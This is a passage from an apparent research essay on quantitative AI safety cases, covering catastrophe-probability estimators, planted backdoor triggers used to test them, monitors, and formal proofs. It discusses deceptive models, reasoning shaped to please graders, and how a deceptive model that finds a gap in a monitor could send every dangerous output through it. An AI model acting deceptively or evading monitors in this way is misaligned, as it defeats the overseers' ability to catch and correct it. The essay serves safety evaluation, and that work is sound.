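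None of these improvements involved a better estimate of p. Most of them changed numbers that people had to supply by judgement. A critic who kept the initial chance of deception at 10% would get a total of about 0.3%, even with the monitor and the auditors. The case therefore depends more on the evidence about deception than on p.

### An alarm that blocks release

The least demanding use of the estimate is as an alarm. If p is above some threshold, the developers don't release the model. The estimate can be wrong by a factor of a million and still work, as long as dangerous models usually score above the threshold and harmless ones below it.

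The best evidence for this would come from testing the estimator on models with planted failures. One team trains models to misbehave on a secret trigger and mixes them with ordinary models. A second team then runs the estimator on all of them without knowing which are which. If the alarm goes off for 60 of 100 models with planted failures, the true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. In the worked case, this range would put the last row between 1.6% and 2.7%.

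Researchers can also use planted failures to check estimates of probabilities too small to measure by sampling. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a particular sequence of three tokens appears in its prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and random 20-token prompts, the sequence has 18 possible positions, so it appears with probability 18/50,000³, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. A five-token sequence would appear with probability 5 × 10⁻²³. The model may also misbehave on prompts without the planted sequence, so these figures are minimums for its total probability of misbehaving. But an estimate far below the minimum is certainly too low, and underestimating the risk is the dangerous error in a safety case.

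Anthropic already uses related evidence. One of its supporting claims is that experience with deliberately adversarial training makes unknown severe misalignment "somewhat unlikely" in the models it covers. Such evidence warrants this cautious wording. If the estimator learns to recognise the usual methods of planting deception, its score on these tests will be weak evidence of how well it works on a naturally deceptive model. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some methods secret from the estimator's designers.

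An alarm can also fail because nobody acts on it. thezvi expects that if a model crossed a developer's formal threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the result. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds in the August report. Developers would be under the same pressure to change or ignore a threshold for p, particularly if false alarms were common, so they should set it in advance and let someone else decide on exceptions.

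### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers often need to know whether an update has made a model more dangerous. Inaccurate estimates can show this, as long as they are off by a similar factor for both versions. If both are 1,000 times too low, for example, the ratio between them is still correct.

How similar they have to be depends on the size of the change. Suppose the new version is actually ten times safer, and each estimate is typically off by one order of magnitude, which is near the lower end of what Parulekar and Liu found across different target tokens. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated, the estimates put the two versions in the wrong order about 24% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, this happens only about 1% of the time.

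Testers can measure this with planted failures too. They could make one model respond to ten secret phrases and a second model to only one of them, so that the first fails ten times as often, then check which has the higher estimate. They would have to repeat the test on the kinds of updates developers actually make. A small change to the weights probably leaves most of the error unchanged, while a new architecture or training method may not.

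A redundant check lowers the estimate but not the risk, so if only the new version contained one, the comparison would be biased in its favor. Even a correct comparison shows only that the new version is safer than the old one. If the old version had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a version with half that risk would still be unacceptable.

### A number to push down

Matolcsi distinguishes between treating an estimate as a real probability, which someone could quote in a safety case, and treating it as a number to reduce through training. The distribution D has to resemble actual use only if the estimate is treated as a real probability, because in training the attacker can propose any distribution on which the estimate is high.

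This use requires less of D but more of the people who choose it. Matolcsi suspects that the attacker's job is very hard. The attacker has to describe a complicated distribution containing only realistic inputs, and guess that the model might misbehave on some of those inputs without being able to name one.

Simpler methods may provide some of the benefit. ARC compares its extrapolation methods with latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb a model's internal activations until it misbehaves and then train it to behave well despite the disturbance. The researchers don't have to find a real input that causes the failure. Matolcsi thinks experiments with far simpler tools than ARC has in mind could be fairly useful.

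Planted failures would directly test whether the training works, because the people who planted the trigger can show it to the model afterwards. Suppose the estimate has fallen a thousandfold. If the model no longer responds to the trigger, training removed the failure. If the model responds as often as before, training only made the estimator less accurate. Developers would need to see the failure removed for many kinds of trigger, including some they had not used while designing the method.

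Anthropic's monitoring depends heavily on the reasoning that models write before they answer. According to thezvi, the August report discloses considerable exposure of that reasoning to grading during training. This could teach a model to write reasoning that graders like, regardless of what it then does. The estimate p may similarly lose its value as an alarm if it is used for training, so a safety case that uses it this way needs different evidence about whether the resulting model is safe.

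### Quoting the estimate as the risk

The most ambitious use of an estimate is to tell a regulator that the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸ per query. This claim is true only if the estimate is accurate in absolute terms, C recognises every kind of catastrophe, and D matches future use. In the worked case, every row below the first would also have to be close to zero.

Planted failures could partly support the claim of accuracy. If 300 blind trials produced no estimate more than ten times too low, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of such errors, at 95% confidence. That bound would hold only for models that resemble the ones in the trials, so the last row would remain.

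The developers could honestly quote the total instead, which was 2.3% before the improvements and 0.08% after them. Those figures look much worse than 10⁻¹⁸, but they include the ways the case might be wrong. The total is still only as reliable as the judgements behind it. Two developers could reach 0.08% with very different assumptions about deception, so a regulator should ask to see the separate rows.

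Matolcsi accepts that a solution for the worst case eventually needs estimates with a real meaning, because without them nothing limits the risk. No existing method provides such estimates for behaviour like M's.

### What a proof or a regret bound would change

If someone proved that C(M(x)) = 0 for every input x that M can receive, the first row of the table would become zero, as would the rows for unexpected inputs and mistakes in the estimate. A deceptive M could still cause a catastrophe, but only one that C doesn't recognise. The developers would have to replace the 2.15% with the chance that M is deceptive and knows of such a catastrophe, and add a row for errors in the proof's assumptions. If these two figures together came to 0.05%, the total would be 0.07%, even without the other improvements.

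Nobody can prove this statement for a large network. But a safety case also depends on the ordinary software around the model, which engineers can verify. They could prove that a counter shuts M off after 10¹⁰ queries, which would make the number in the first row an enforced limit rather than a forecast. They could also prove that M's outputs reach the outside world only through the monitor, using an operating system kernel such as seL4 to isolate the programs from each other.

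Anthropic's lapse with its bioweapon filters shows the value of such guarantees. Engineers could prove that every request passes through a filter before reaching the model, and then estimate how often the filter fails. The proof would cover only the routes listed in its specification. If the engineers forgot that contractors use a separate route, the proof would still be correct, but the filter would be off for those contractors.

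Such a gap is much more serious when the model is deceptive. If one output in 1,000 bypasses the monitor at random, the monitor still checks 99.9% of accidentally dangerous outputs. But a deceptive model that discovers the gap can send every dangerous output through it.

A regret bound could cover a different component, a learning program that decides which kinds of M's outputs to send to human reviewers, who can read only a few each day. The program's task resembles the bandit games described earlier, since it repeatedly makes the same sort of choice, gets a reward for each violation the reviewers find, and may face an opponent that adapts. The bound would ensure that, over many rounds, the reviewers find nearly as many violations as the best choice could guarantee. Missing some violations because of regret would be tolerable for spam or minor rule-breaking but not for doomsday devices.

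Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm would fit more naturally in the first row, because it applies to individual actions. The chance δ that its guarantee fails would need a separate row. At a δ of 1%, that row alone could be ten times the 0.1% limit, but a smaller δ would loosen the bound in the first row.

If an argument has nine proved steps and one estimated step, its conclusion is an estimate, and reviewers should concentrate on the estimated step. Combining proofs with estimates can still lower the total a great deal. In the worked case, a monitor that stops nine in ten of a deceptive model's attempts lowers the last row from 2.15% to about 0.2%, but only if M can't get around the monitor. The developers would therefore gain far more from proving that M can't get around it than from lowering p by another ten orders of magnitude.
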